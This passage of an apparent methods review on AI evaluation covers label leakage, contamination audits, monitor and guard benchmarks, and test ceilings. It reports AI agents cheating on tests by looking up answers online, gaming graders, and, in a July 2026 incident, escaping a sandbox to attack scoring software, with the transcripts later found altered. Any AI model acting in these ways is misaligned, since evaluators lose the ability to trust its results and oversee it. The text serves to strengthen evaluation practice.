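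Dates were the most obvious leak. WikiMIA's members came from pages about events before 2017, and its non-members came from pages about events from 2023 onwards. A rule based only on the latest date in each text had a hit rate of 52.3%. In the first set of preprints, the years in the citations were enough to reveal the label.

Narrowing the gap to one month weakened the leak but didn't remove it. Preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a template phrase from a conference with a March deadline.

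LAION-MI shows why it is hard to repair a test after building it. Its designers translated the non-members' captions into English, filtered the images in the same way as the members', and selected a subset on which a classifier separated the two groups poorly on average. Some outliers remained easy to separate, and Das and colleagues found them by looking for rare words and characters, including Russian letters that look like Latin ones. Their method caught 8.9% of members with a 1% false alarm rate. That is a balanced accuracy of only about 54%, but if members and non-members are equally common, nine in ten of the flagged captions are members. An audit that reports only an average can miss this kind of leak.

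These results show that the tests could not distinguish methods that detect membership from methods that use dates or word choice, but they don't prove that the published methods used either. Das and colleagues note that, in other work, some attacks failed once the difference in dates was removed. They also argue that the flaw extends to studies that built on these datasets, such as one on whether watermarks hinder membership inference. They recommended returning to models whose developers had split the data at random before training.

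### Forty certified domains and a sign test

The benchmark in *The Oversight Gap* has a clear case of the label leaking through the choice of values. In each session, an assistant states a personal detail, which in a leaking session belongs to another customer. In the version meant to be undecidable, the customer's own value and the other customer's value are equally plausible, so a monitor that reads one session should score 50%.

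At first, the benchmark's author wrote one pair of values by hand for each of 40 domains (kinds of personal detail). Two frontier language models then independently judged whether each domain was undecidable from a single session and whether its values were plausible. Both certified all 40 without raising concerns.

A sign test contradicted them. In 28 of the pairs, the two values could be put in order, and the foreign value was the larger, later or higher-tier one in 25. If the choice of values had been unbiased, each pair would have been as likely to go one way as the other. The probability of 25 or more would then have been

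$$\frac{\binom{28}{25}+\binom{28}{26}+\binom{28}{27}+\binom{28}{28}}{2^{28}}=\frac{3276+378+28+1}{268{,}435{,}456}\approx1.37\times10^{-5}$$

Counting an equally strong bias in the other direction doubles this to $2.7\times10^{-5}$.

A detector given both values in each pair would score 25/28 (89%) by flagging the larger one. A monitor sees only one value, so it would score lower, but a rough threshold for high values would still put it above chance.

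Repairing the benchmark undid three of its findings and showed that the leak had raised some monitors' scores and lowered at least one's. One model had seemed beyond help because it scored exactly 50% under every procedure, but it reached 79% on the repaired version. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but this effect reversed. The average score of monitors that received the customer's true value fell from 90% to 68.2%, because they had been relying partly on the size of the values instead of the comparison.

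The judges probably missed the bias because no single domain shows it. One of two numbers is nearly always larger, so it isn't suspicious when the foreign one is larger in a particular pair. The pattern appears only across the whole set, where counting how often the foreign number is larger reveals it immediately. *The Oversight Gap* also concludes that a judge of plausibility is badly suited to claims about what an input does not contain. Agreement between two judges adds little if both have the same weakness.

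The repair was to stop choosing. Each domain now has a pool of four interchangeable values. The software draws two different values at random and tosses a fair coin to decide which is the customer's own and which is foreign. For any value $v$ in the pool,

$$P(\text{own}=v)=P(\text{foreign}=v)=\tfrac14$$

because every pair that contains $v$ is as likely to give it one role as the other. A clean session shows the own value and a leaking session shows the foreign one, so the shown value has the same distribution in both. If the rest of the session depends only on that value or on random choices unrelated to the class, the complete sessions also have the same distribution. Their TV is zero, and no monitor can beat 50%. If large values look suspicious, they now look equally suspicious in both classes.

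The condition about the rest of the session needs its own check. In a longer version with many turns of tool calls and results, an automatic search found two filler sentences that happened to contain values from the pools.

The researcher also has to toss the coin again for each run. A single draw of 40 pairs has about a 1 in 13 chance of making the foreign value the larger one in at least 25 of them. If a researcher kept such a draw as a fixed test set, a monitor could score above 60% on it just by flagging the larger value in each pair.

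### How to run the audit

Random assignment is the best protection against leakage, but it covers only the features that the researcher randomises. An audit looks for leaks through other features. It uses several checks because each one can miss leaks that another would find.

The researcher first lists suspect cues and trains a classifier on each one alone, without the behavioural evidence. For the partner game, one classifier might receive only the reply times and another only the length of the log. A last classifier should receive all the cues together, because weak cues can predict the label better in combination. For example, if nine independent cues each predict the label correctly 55% of the time, their majority vote is correct 62% of the time.

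A related check is whether surface cues explain the observer's answers. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) asks language models to choose between two passages, to see whether the models share human illusions about time. It scores both passages in each of 250 pairs on 15 measures, including length, word frequency and sentiment, and uses the differences to predict which passage the model chose. It then repeats the test with both passages rewritten to neutralise the cues. The rewriting also needs checking, so an automatic filter looks for leftover cue words and unequal lengths, and it removes 25 of the 250 rewritten pairs.

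Next, the researcher removes the behavioural evidence and trains the oracle again on what is left. Its score must fall to chance. This test catches leaks nobody thought to list. The researcher can delete the moves from every record, but the deletions must look the same in both classes. If the researcher blanks out only the defections, the number of blanks reveals the partner's type. A safer way is to run both arms with the same partner, always the 10% type, and keep everything else that differed between them, such as the server, the scripts and the file names. In the example with the late replies, the oracle would still score 70%.

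If the design guarantees that there is no evidence, any improvement is a warning of a leak, and a real improvement proves one. *The Oversight Gap* tried instructing monitors to check whether the stated value was of the right kind. On its undecidable sessions, the average went from 50.3% to 49.2%, so this comparison showed no sign of a leak.

Shuffling the labels tests the oracle's training procedure. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trains probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) to recognise attempts to extract confidential text such as the system prompt. When retrained on randomly shuffled labels, the probes had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.52. The preprint rightly concludes that the probes were not memorising individual examples, but it goes too far in concluding that the evaluation pipeline is free of contamination. Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the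 data, including any link to a leaked cue, so a test in which all the attacks were longer than the normal requests would also pass.

A sham change tests whether an observer is reacting to a change or to traces of the process that made it. The researcher performs every step of producing a changed episode except the change itself. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which studies how image classifiers use misleading visual cues, processes the same region of its sham images with the same editing software but leaves the cue in place. Other controls alter an area of the same size next to the cue or elsewhere in the image. If an observer reacts as much to the sham as to the real change, it is probably reacting to traces of the editing.

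A sham can account for most of an apparent effect. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (2026) examines whether people search the web more after a chatbot answers them. Under the usual comparison with users who were similarly active over the past month, timestamps inserted at moments when nothing happened reproduce about 75% of the increase (95% interval 62% to 92%). The preprint also simulates a world where the true effect is zero but the timing of events depends on recent activity that the matching ignores. The matching then produces a false effect, and a standard placebo check can't distinguish this world from one in which the matching works. A sham that finds no effect is therefore informative only to the extent that it resembles the real change.

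The last precaution is to match the arms and run them in random order. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a timing leak that survived careful matching. The experiment used simulated robots controlled by language models. In sham episodes, the robots' software received harmless content through the same channels as an attack. Any text had the same tags and length as the attack's text. Clean episodes received nothing.

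Singh compared the sham and clean episodes on the number of model calls, planned paths, executed plans and safety vetoes, and found no significant difference. A classifier given the records of how each episode ran still distinguished them, with an AUROC of 0.631 (95% interval 0.526 to 0.736). The episodes ran in waves, and the arms always started in the same order within a wave, so start time alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.587. In the next campaign, Singh drew a new random order for every wave, and the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.463.

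### How large a leak can go unnoticed

A result at chance rules out only leaks above a certain size. With 200 balanced items, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx3.5\text{ points}$$

so the 95% margin is about ±7 points. A cue-only classifier that scores exactly 50% could have a true accuracy of 55%.

A researcher can exclude a leak only if the upper limit of the score falls below the size that matters. Excluding a 5-point leak four times out of five takes about 620 items, the same number needed to reveal a ceiling of 55% with a trained oracle. Excluding a 2-point leak with the same reliability takes about 3,900 items. The limit applies only to the classifier used.

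An undetected leak matters more when the ceiling is near chance. In the half-hidden partner game, a cue that is right 55% of the time raises the ceiling only from 70.1% to 70.9%. If the two partners play identically, the same cue raises it from 50% to 55%, so an undetectable change becomes slightly detectable. Audits therefore need the most data in tests near chance, where a researcher wants to claim that nobody could have noticed the change.

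Singh's second campaign shows the limits of a small audit. A service failure removed 24 episodes, leaving 48 for the comparison of sham and clean. The AUROC was 0.463, with an interval from 0.293 to 0.633. That interval still included 0.631, the value that revealed the leak in the first campaign. The audit therefore adds little evidence that launch order no longer reveals the arm, and the reason to believe it is mainly that the order was random.

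In the same campaign, the classifier scored below chance at separating attack from sham episodes, with an AUROC of 0.307 (0.164 to 0.468). Singh points out that this also counts as discrimination, since reversing the classifier's ranking would give 0.693. Cross-validation on so few episodes can push a score below 0.5 even when there is no difference to detect, so a researcher would want to test it on fresh episodes before calling this a leak.

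Planting a leak tests whether the audit can find one. When Singh's classifiers also received the log fields that name the arm, their AUROC was 1.000. That leak is easy to find, so a planted cue that indicates the correct label only 55% or 60% of the time would be a better test of the audit's sensitivity.

### From a readable label to a changed decision

A cue can predict the label without affecting the observer. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026, preprint) audits tests for guards, which are monitors that approve or block an agent's actions before they run. The audit checks separately whether a simple cue predicts the label, whether the guard's decisions correlate with the cue, and whether changing only the cue changes the decision.

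Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that simple cues predicted the labels well in all three datasets they examined. One of these, LinuxArena, contains records of agents working in live software environments, including some agents that carry out an attack. Removing duplicates left 176 attacks and 400 honest records. The attacks used shorter shell commands on average, and command length alone gave an AUROC of 0.910. A trained oracle with an AUROC of 0.93 on these records might therefore have learned little about attacks.

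In a dataset of steps from AgentDojo, a benchmark on malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data, the label could often be predicted from the tool's name alone. A lookup table that gave each tool its most common label had an F1 of 0.901 when the test steps came from the same domains as the training steps. When a whole domain was held out, F1 fell to 0.495, partly because only 17% of steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain. To reveal this kind of leak, the split has to keep whole domains apart, not just keep each episode whole.

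The third dataset, from AgentHarm, consists of harmful and harmless requests. Harmful interactions averaged 7.29 recorded steps and harmless ones 1.65, so a step's late position was itself a sign of harm. Labelling every step unsafe gave an F1 of 0.836 but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

To see whether guards respond to such cues, Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked at a pair of tags that AgentDojo puts around injected text. The tags appear in the history of all 352 unsafe steps and 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.5% of the safe steps with the tags and 0.4% of those without. The safe steps with and without tags also differ in their requests, histories and risks, so the tags may not explain the whole gap.

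They therefore edited the cue in 64 fixed steps, half of them safe, and called the guard three times on each version. One edit replaced the tags with tags labelling the text as untrusted external content. Another replaced the tool names with meaningless codes. A placebo changed only the spacing of the input. They ran the original, edited and placebo calls in mixed order so that drift in the service would not be mistaken for an effect of the edits.

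| Edit | Change in blocking, Claude Haiku 4.5 (95% interval) | Change in blocking, GPT-5.6 Luna (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New tags | −8.3 points (−15.1 to −2.5) | 0.0 (−3.1 to 3.2) |
| Coded tool names | +11.5 (2.7 to 20.6) | +1.0 (−2.1 to 4.4) |
| Spacing only | −1.6 (−6.8 to 2.8) | +1.0 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. Its accuracy was 73.4% on the original steps, 81.8% with the new tags and 62.0% with the coded names. The way a test presents the same actions can therefore change a guard's score by about 20 points. Luna blocked tagged safe steps 10.5 points more often than untagged ones, yet changing the tags had no measurable effect on its decisions. An association between a cue and an observer's decisions is a reason to run the paired test, but it can't replace that test.

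The edits aren't perfectly neutral either. The new tags make it clearer that the text comes from outside, which a good guard should take into account, and a meaningless tool name may reasonably make a guard more cautious. Nobody did a blind check of whether the edited steps deserved the same labels as the originals. The results show that Haiku is sensitive to these edits, but not how much of that sensitivity is a mistake.

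### Labels that guide the choice of model

A label can also leak through the researcher's own decisions. The estimate of the ceiling is then too high, even though the observation stream may be clean and the true ceiling unchanged.

In the preprint *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) measured this in graph-level anomaly detection, where each case is a whole network, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. The detector trains only on normal examples and then has to pick out the unusual ones. Software usually saves several states of a detector, called checkpoints, during training. The software of UB-GOLD, a widely used benchmark, kept the checkpoint with the highest AUROC on the test set. The detector never trained on an anomaly, but the choice of checkpoint depended on knowing which test cases were anomalies. Of 14 other code bases that Lu and Yan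 examined, eight also used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings.

This raised the average AUROC of 12 detectors across nine datasets by 5.12 points on a scale of 0 to 100 (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24), compared with using the last checkpoint. Some of the gain could be real, because a middle checkpoint may be better than the last one. To check, Lu and Yan took eight of the datasets, chose the checkpoint on one half of the test cases and measured it on the other half. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 2.86 points. Choosing and measuring on the same half added another 3.64 points, so more than half of the total gain of 6.50 came from reusing the labels.

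They also shuffled the test labels, so the labels were unrelated to the graphs, and picked the checkpoint that scored best on them. It still scored 3.80 points higher than the last checkpoint. This figure is an upper bound because the search covered more checkpoints than the original software would have tried, but it shows how much picking the highest of many noisy scores can raise a result when there is no signal. Picking a trained oracle's checkpoint by its test score would inflate the ceiling in the same way, and the observer would appear to miss evidence that doesn't exist.

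Lu and Yan also found a leak in the test cases. A reference method that used only each network's size and density had an AUROC of 98.7 on one dataset, AIDS. When they paired normal and anomalous test cases of similar size in six datasets, the average AUROC of eight detectors fell from 61.1 to 53.8. Much of the detectors' modest success therefore seems to have come from size, though the paired cases were not a random sample and may differ in other ways.

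A controlled experiment supports this reading. Lu and Yan altered the rings in normal molecules, sometimes keeping the numbers of atoms and bonds the same and sometimes letting the molecule grow. They counted a detector as blind to a kind of edit if its average AUROC was 60 or less. Across eight detectors and three kinds of edit, 75% of the combinations were blind when size stayed the same, compared with 12.5% when the molecule grew. Counting the rings gave AUROCs of up to 95.3 on the size-preserving edits, so the molecules contained evidence of the change that most of the detectors missed.

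## Contamination: has the observer met the test before?

Contamination occurs when the observer saw test material or answers in training, or can look them up while the test runs. It can make the score too high even when the test passes a leakage audit, because the audit searches the episodes for stray cues and the episodes themselves can be clean.

Suppose a researcher publishes 200 half-hidden partner games with each partner's type, and a language model later trains on the file. If the model is then used as the observer, and it scores 60% on new games but has memorised the answers to 30% of the published ones, it would average 72% on the published set, which is above the 70.1% ceiling.

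The ceiling is still correct for new games. It limits what an observer can infer from the ten rounds, and a memorised answer adds information about one particular game from outside those rounds.

An answer that the observer finds in a page or file during the test, by contrast, becomes part of what it observes. The real observation stream then contains more information than the one the researcher used to calculate the ceiling. If the observer can always find a log containing the partner's type, the ceiling for the real stream is 100%.

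A score reliably above the ceiling is therefore a warning of contamination, as well as of a leak or a miscalculation. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues similarly, but without a ceiling, that combining an uncontaminated model's results under noisy conditions should not systematically beat its result under clean ones. Beating the clean result is a weaker warning than beating the ceiling, because a model's clean result is not the best possible one. An imperfect method can improve when it gets less information, as Butt's fraud detector did with coarser ratings.

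A score below the ceiling doesn't show that a test is uncontaminated. The observer in the example reaches 70.1% only after memorising about a quarter of the games. With 200 games, it would have to memorise 40% of them to score about 76%, the point at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

To use a memorised answer, the observer must also recognise the game. About 40% of half-hidden games show no defection and look identical, so the observer would need a case number or a fixed order to tell them apart. Conversations between language models are rarely identical, and a single distinctive sentence may be enough to recognise one.

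### Answers found while the test runs

The US standards institute NIST has documented this in its own tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a language-model tool to search its records of past tests, and people then checked each successful case. Hamin and Edelman reported the findings in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* in November 2025. CAISI uses the term *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real situation the test imitates.

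One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions. In each, the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Earlier competitors had posted walkthroughs online, and CAISI found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 using them to solve a challenge and one case of o3 doing so. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real bugs in open-source software that the maintainers have since fixed. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install packages, and o3 twice used it to read a newer version of the code.

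Some cases would have occurred even without internet access. Agents found one Cybench flag in a configuration file inside the test environment. Anthropic's Opus 4 searched a project's version history and saw later changes to the code, though not the fix it needed.

Hamin and Edelman report that solution contamination accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Their search tool may have missed cases. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successful cheating.

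These figures are for models from 2025 and earlier. NIST (2025) expected that cheating could become a larger problem as models improve. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes more recent tests of hacking ability, in which all five models tried to get around the rules. That count includes forbidden shortcuts of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the models looked for answers.

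CAISI separates solution contamination from *grader gaming*, where an agent satisfies the scoring software without doing the task. In a detection test, an observer that learns the partner's type by reading it in a log has contaminated the test. An observer could instead game the grader by overwriting the file where the software records the observer's mistakes, without learning anything about the partner.

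Contamination can be far more common when the task includes searching the web. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web before it answers, on six public medical benchmarks. The agent retrieved the answer from a web page for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older benchmark. When it found an answer, its accuracy was usually above 95%.

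Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, but the evidence is weak. They tested 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, and the agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of them. The 4% appears to be the difference between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 for which no search result pointed to benchmark material (20.8%), but those 77 may have been harder.

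### How much contamination an audit can detect

A researcher usually can't inspect a model's training data and has to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to the wording of an item if the item was in its training data. This kind of audit is also a detection test, so there is a limit to how well it can detect contamination from the behaviour observed.

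Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, an August preprint, derive this limit. Suppose the model has seen a share $\alpha$ of the items. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of its behaviour on unseen items and $P_1$ the distribution on seen ones. The behaviour on a randomly chosen item then follows

$$Q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)P_0+\alpha P_1$$

The difference between seen and unseen items enters through

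$$\rho^2=\sum_y\frac{[P_1(y)-P_0(y)]^2}{P_0(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible outcomes. If the auditor examines $m$ independent items, detection depends on $\alpha\rho\sqrt m$.

Take a check that labels half of all unseen items "familiar" and three quarters of seen ones. This gives $\rho=0.5$. If the model has seen 10% of the items, the share labelled "familiar" rises only from 50% to 52.5%. With 3,600 items, the expected count rises from 1,800 to 1,890, while chance moves it by about 30 in either direction. The increase is three times the chance variation, which is what the formula gives:

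$$\alpha\rho\sqrt m=0.1\times0.5\times60=3$$

An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this contamination about nine times out of ten. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 2,500 items.

Small audits face a strict limit. Shihab and colleagues bound the total variation distance between $m$ outcomes from a clean test and $m$ from a contaminated one, which gives

$$\text{detection rate}\le\text{false-alarm rate}+\tfrac12\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m-1}$$

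With 36 items in the same example, no audit with a 5% false-alarm rate can detect the contamination more than about 20% of the time. If $\rho$ is zero, no number of items is enough.

An audit using the 200 published partner games would also be weak. With $\rho=0.5$, the observer would need to have seen about 35% of the games for the auditor to detect it four times out of five. If the observer had memorised a quarter of the games, enough to raise its score from 60% to the ceiling, the auditor would miss the contamination nearly half the time.

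The formula assumes that the auditor can estimate $P_0$ and $P_1$ from comparable seen and unseen items, which an outside auditor of a closed model generally doesn't have. It also assumes that training on some items doesn't change the model's behaviour on the others. Several answers to the same item count as one observation.

Shihab and colleagues tested whether measurements on comparison items could predict how often an audit would succeed. They replaced $\rho$ with a quantity they could measure, the difference between a score's averages on seen and unseen items divided by its standard deviation on unseen ones. This can't exceed $\rho$. Across six combinations of model and text collection, the predictions accounted for 83–98% of the variation in detection rates ($R^2$). They were less precise where the chance of detection was moderate.

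However, all six combinations failed a leakage check. The seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and a classifier given only the texts separated them with an AUROC of about 0.95. The results therefore show that the method can predict an audit's power, but not that the audit was detecting memory.

To remove this problem, Shihab and colleagues split single collections at random and trained models on one half. Nine of twelve combinations passed the checks. For these they calculated the number of items needed to detect contamination of 20% four times out of five, using

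$$m\approx\left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

where $e$ is the measured substitute for $\rho$, with an adjustment for the limited number of clean items. The formula failed in all nine. It prescribed between 14 and 72 items, and the audits then detected the contamination in 1% to 74% of trials instead of 80%.

The measured difference between seen and unseen items had mostly stayed stable, so the failures probably came from the formula's normal approximation, which is poor for so few items, and from a conservative significance test. Shihab and colleagues did not separate these causes. The failures also do not show that the formula is wrong for audits with thousands of items, such as the one in the example.

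Simulating the audit worked better. A planning program repeatedly drew items from the comparison data and ran the audit on them until it found a sufficient number of items. In eight of the nine combinations, the resulting audits detected contamination in 78.5–92% of trials. The program gave no number for the ninth, where the formula's audit had detected contamination 1% of the time.

In a separate experiment, Shihab and colleagues deliberately contaminated a small model, Pythia-160m. They continued its training on ordinary text mixed with four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They compared these items with 200 withheld ones, and repeated the training without the planted items as a control. The table shows how much larger the difference between planted and withheld items was than in the control, in standardised units averaged over five training runs.

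| What the model saw | Extra difference |
|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 |
| Questions with shuffled words | 0.44 |
| Answers only | −0.01 |

The first three rows came in the same order in all five runs, but the differences between neighbouring rows were not statistically significant after correction. The comparison is also uneven, because only 138 paraphrases passed the quality checks. The last row matters most for a detection test, because a leaked list of labels could be all an observer needs. Exposure to answers alone had seemed to leave a trace, but the same trace appeared in the control.

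Published audits are often wrong even on known cases. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested three methods on 25 models. One raised false alarms when the suspect and comparison texts differed in style or subject, one had too little statistical power on a benchmark of normal size, and one could not determine whether a model had seen a particular part of a benchmark. According to Shihab and colleagues, only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct.

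### Looking for familiarity inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal activity could look for signs of memory by training a probe on that activity to separate suspect items from items the model has not seen. If the probe succeeds, the cause may be memory, or it may be a difference between the texts, as in the membership tests that blind classifiers passed.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, shows that the probe's accuracy can be misleading. On WikiMIA, the test with the date leak, a classifier that never used the audited model had a balanced accuracy of about 86%. Subtracting that classifier's accuracy from the probe's doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how many text features the auditor gives the classifier. Too many features for the available sample make the classifier less accurate, so the probe seems to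 have found something beyond what the text features explain. In simulations without contamination, one such statistic gave false positives 3% of the time with 96 features and 99% with 1,200.

Braun's protocol has four parts:

1. Read the model's activity before the answer appears in the text. Otherwise the probe might detect only that the model finds the answer easy, which is the effect that contamination is supposed to explain.
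2. Compare the probe's accuracy between layers instead of using its overall level.
3. Subtract a placebo baseline. The auditor splits unseen items into two groups whose texts differ about as much as the suspect and unseen sets do, and measures how well a probe separates them at each layer. This requires twice as many unseen items as suspect ones.
4. Run a permutation test that refits the probe after every shuffle.

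The statistic is

$$T=\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(B_\ell-B_\ell^{\text{placebo}}),\qquad\sum_\ell w_\ell=0$$

where $B_\ell$ is balanced accuracy at layer $\ell$. Because the weights $w_\ell$ add up to zero, a constant advantage at every layer cancels out. The placebo is needed because ordinary differences in text can be easier to read in some layers than in others. In one simulation without contamination, the comparison between layers gave false alarms 72% of the time without the placebo and 5% with it.

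The protocol was less convincing on real models. The best test used 1.4-billion-parameter models whose developers had deliberately added 7 or 50 copies of a random part of the benchmark PIQA to the training data. The rest of the benchmark served as the unseen set. Text alone barely separated the two sets, with a balanced accuracy of about 51%.

One of four comparisons seemed significant, with p = 0.0075. But it came from the model with 7 copies, although 50 copies should leave a stronger trace, and the effect reversed when the probe was given only the question. Braun then repeated the placebo split with eight random seeds. The baseline varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance results it was meant to correct. Including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, so Braun reported no detection.

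There is therefore still no proof that language models carry a sign of familiarity that a linear probe can read. Braun's negative results don't rule it out, because they cover few models and benchmarks and because nobody has established how many copies of an item the protocol would need to detect familiarity with it. The protocol also requires access to the model's internals and a comparable set of unseen items, which most benchmarks lack.

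### What preventive controls leave open

Audits can miss a lot of contamination, so preventing it is usually more reliable than looking for it afterwards. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types according to which controls it survives. The examples in the table apply these types to detection tests.

| Type | Example in a detection test | Main control |
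|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model trained on the games and their answers | Keep the test set private |
| Derivative | It trained on the incident report behind a test case | Check the sources of each item |
| Temporal | It read about a fraud that the test asks it to spot in earlier records | Use cases still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | It learned the pattern that all the episodes follow | Vary the pattern and compare scores |
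| Acquired | It finds the partner's type in a log during the test | Isolate the test and review transcripts |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination. It is more useful if the researcher draws it at random from the same pool as a published set, as Braun recommends, because the difference between an observer's scores on the two sets then measures the effect of publication. With 200 published and 200 withheld partner games, an observer that had memorised 30% of the published games would average 72% on those and 60% on the others. The comparison would detect this about four times out of five, even though a score of 72% on its own is too close to the ceiling to be a reliable warning.

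Generating new episodes from fresh random seeds makes memorised answers to old ones useless, but an observer may still have learned the published generator. That knowledge can't raise its score above the ceiling, which already assumes full knowledge of both behaviours, but a high score may then reflect a rule fitted to that generator. For example, an observer could have learned from the half-hidden game that one visible defection indicates the worse partner. It would score 70.1% on new half-hidden games, which equals the ceiling. If every defection became visible, the same rule would score 66.0% against a ceiling of 79.3%.

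Angulo and colleagues recommend testing for such familiarity by changing the test in ways that preserve the skill being tested, and choosing those changes before scoring. When a change also moves the ceiling, as it does here, the researcher should compare how far each score falls below its ceiling instead of comparing the scores themselves.

Marker strings, also called canaries, are unique sequences of characters in a benchmark's files. Developers can search their training data for these strings and remove the files that contain them, and an auditor can check whether a model reproduces them. The markers have to be in the files from the start, and Braun notes that widely used benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag have none. The control depends on developers filtering their data, and it fails if someone paraphrases the items or copies them without the marker. A model that can't reproduce the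 marker may still have seen the items.

Restricting network access blocks online answers but not memorised ones or those left in the test environment. It also blocks legitimate uses of the internet. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes agents that went online to install software and read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but allows package installation and access to approved sites in its hacking tests. It advises benchmark developers to consider sharing solutions only on request, and evaluators to state the rules clearly and enforce them. Angulo and colleagues don't count instructions as a control, because instructions work only if the system under test obeys them.

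Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking ability and broke into outside systems. As Angulo and colleagues recount, OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the attack targeted the scoring software. The investigators also found that the transcripts had been altered. An evaluator who suspects such a breach therefore needs records that the agent can't change.

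## Setting the difficulty between trivial and invisible

Even a test free of leaks and contamination can reveal little about the observers. If the ceiling is close to the floor, all observers score about the same because there is hardly any evidence to find. If a simple rule reaches the ceiling, the test can't distinguish a sophisticated observer from a crude one. In a useful test, the ceiling is well above the floor and simple rules score well below the ceiling, so observers' scores have room to differ.

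The half-hidden partner game doesn't meet the second condition. Its ceiling is 70.1%, and an observer reaches it by answering "30%" after any visible defection. More rounds would raise the ceiling, but the best rule would still only count defections.

Suppose instead that both types of partner defect once in each pair of rounds, and the observer sees every move. One type picks the round at random, while the other picks the second round 80% of the time. After 20 rounds, an observer that counts defections is right 50% of the time, because the count is always ten. An observer that remembers only the last two rounds can reach 65%. One that counts how many of the ten pairs ended with a defection can reach 85.4%, which is the ceiling.

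### Reading a threshold from the psychometric curve

Psychologists describe difficulty with a psychometric curve, which plots how often an observer detects a signal against its strength. In the partner game, the strength is the difference between the two partners' defection rates. The table gives the ceiling for ten half-hidden rounds when the better partner defects in 10% of rounds.

| Worse partner's defection rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
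|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on balanced accuracy | 50% | 62.5% | 70.1% | 83.5% | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The curve levels off below 100% because chance sometimes hides nearly all the defections, even those of a partner that always defects.

A threshold is the strength of the difference at which the curve crosses a chosen level, often 75%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The ideal observer's threshold here is a defection rate of about 38%. An observer that made perfect use of only the last five rounds would have a threshold of about 46%, so it would need a defection rate about 8 percentage points higher to detect the difference as reliably. Because the curve covers several levels of difficulty, the researcher doesn't have to guess the right one in advance.

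Some tests have no 75% threshold. With a single half-hidden round, the ceiling is 72.5% even for a partner that always defects.

A curve of hit rates alone can mislead, since an observer that always answers "changed" has a hit rate of 100% at every strength of change. The researcher should plot balanced accuracy, or show the false-alarm rate as well. In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) test whether an AI agent's answers have changed between two dates. They plot the detection rates for changed agents (hits) and unchanged agents (false alarms) at eight strengths of change, along with a reference curve from an oracle that knows how they generated the data.

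The signal being varied also has to reach the observer. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents completed ten psychology experiments in a web browser. In one, 200 dots move on a screen, and a varying share of them move in the same direction. People answer more accurately as that share grows. The agents received one screenshot per step, and a single still image doesn't show motion. If that was all they received, the ceiling was at chance however large the share, and we could learn nothing about the agents from a flat curve.

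Yet Gemini 3 Flash beat chance in nine of ten sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the task only once, but its published scores imply it was more accurate than the average person in the original study. These agents must have received more than one still image of each trial, or found the answer some other way. This is a reason to check the observation stream before interpreting the curve.

### Changing one control at a time

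The table above changes the size of the difference. A researcher can also change how many episodes carry the difference. Suppose a changed episode contains a visible difference with probability λ and otherwise looks exactly like a normal one. If $V$ is the distribution of episodes that carry the difference, then

$$P_1=(1-\lambda)P_0+\lambda V,\qquad \mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)=\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0,V)$$

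If the visible difference never occurs in a normal episode, $\mathrm{TV}(P_0,V)$ is 1. The total variation distance between $P_0$ and the mixture is then λ, and the ceiling is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\lambda$. The ceiling rises linearly from 50% to 100% as λ goes from 0 to 1, and the researcher doesn't have to estimate it. *The Oversight Gap* uses this mixture for its graded test of data leaks, where λ is the probability that a leaked value has an obviously wrong type.

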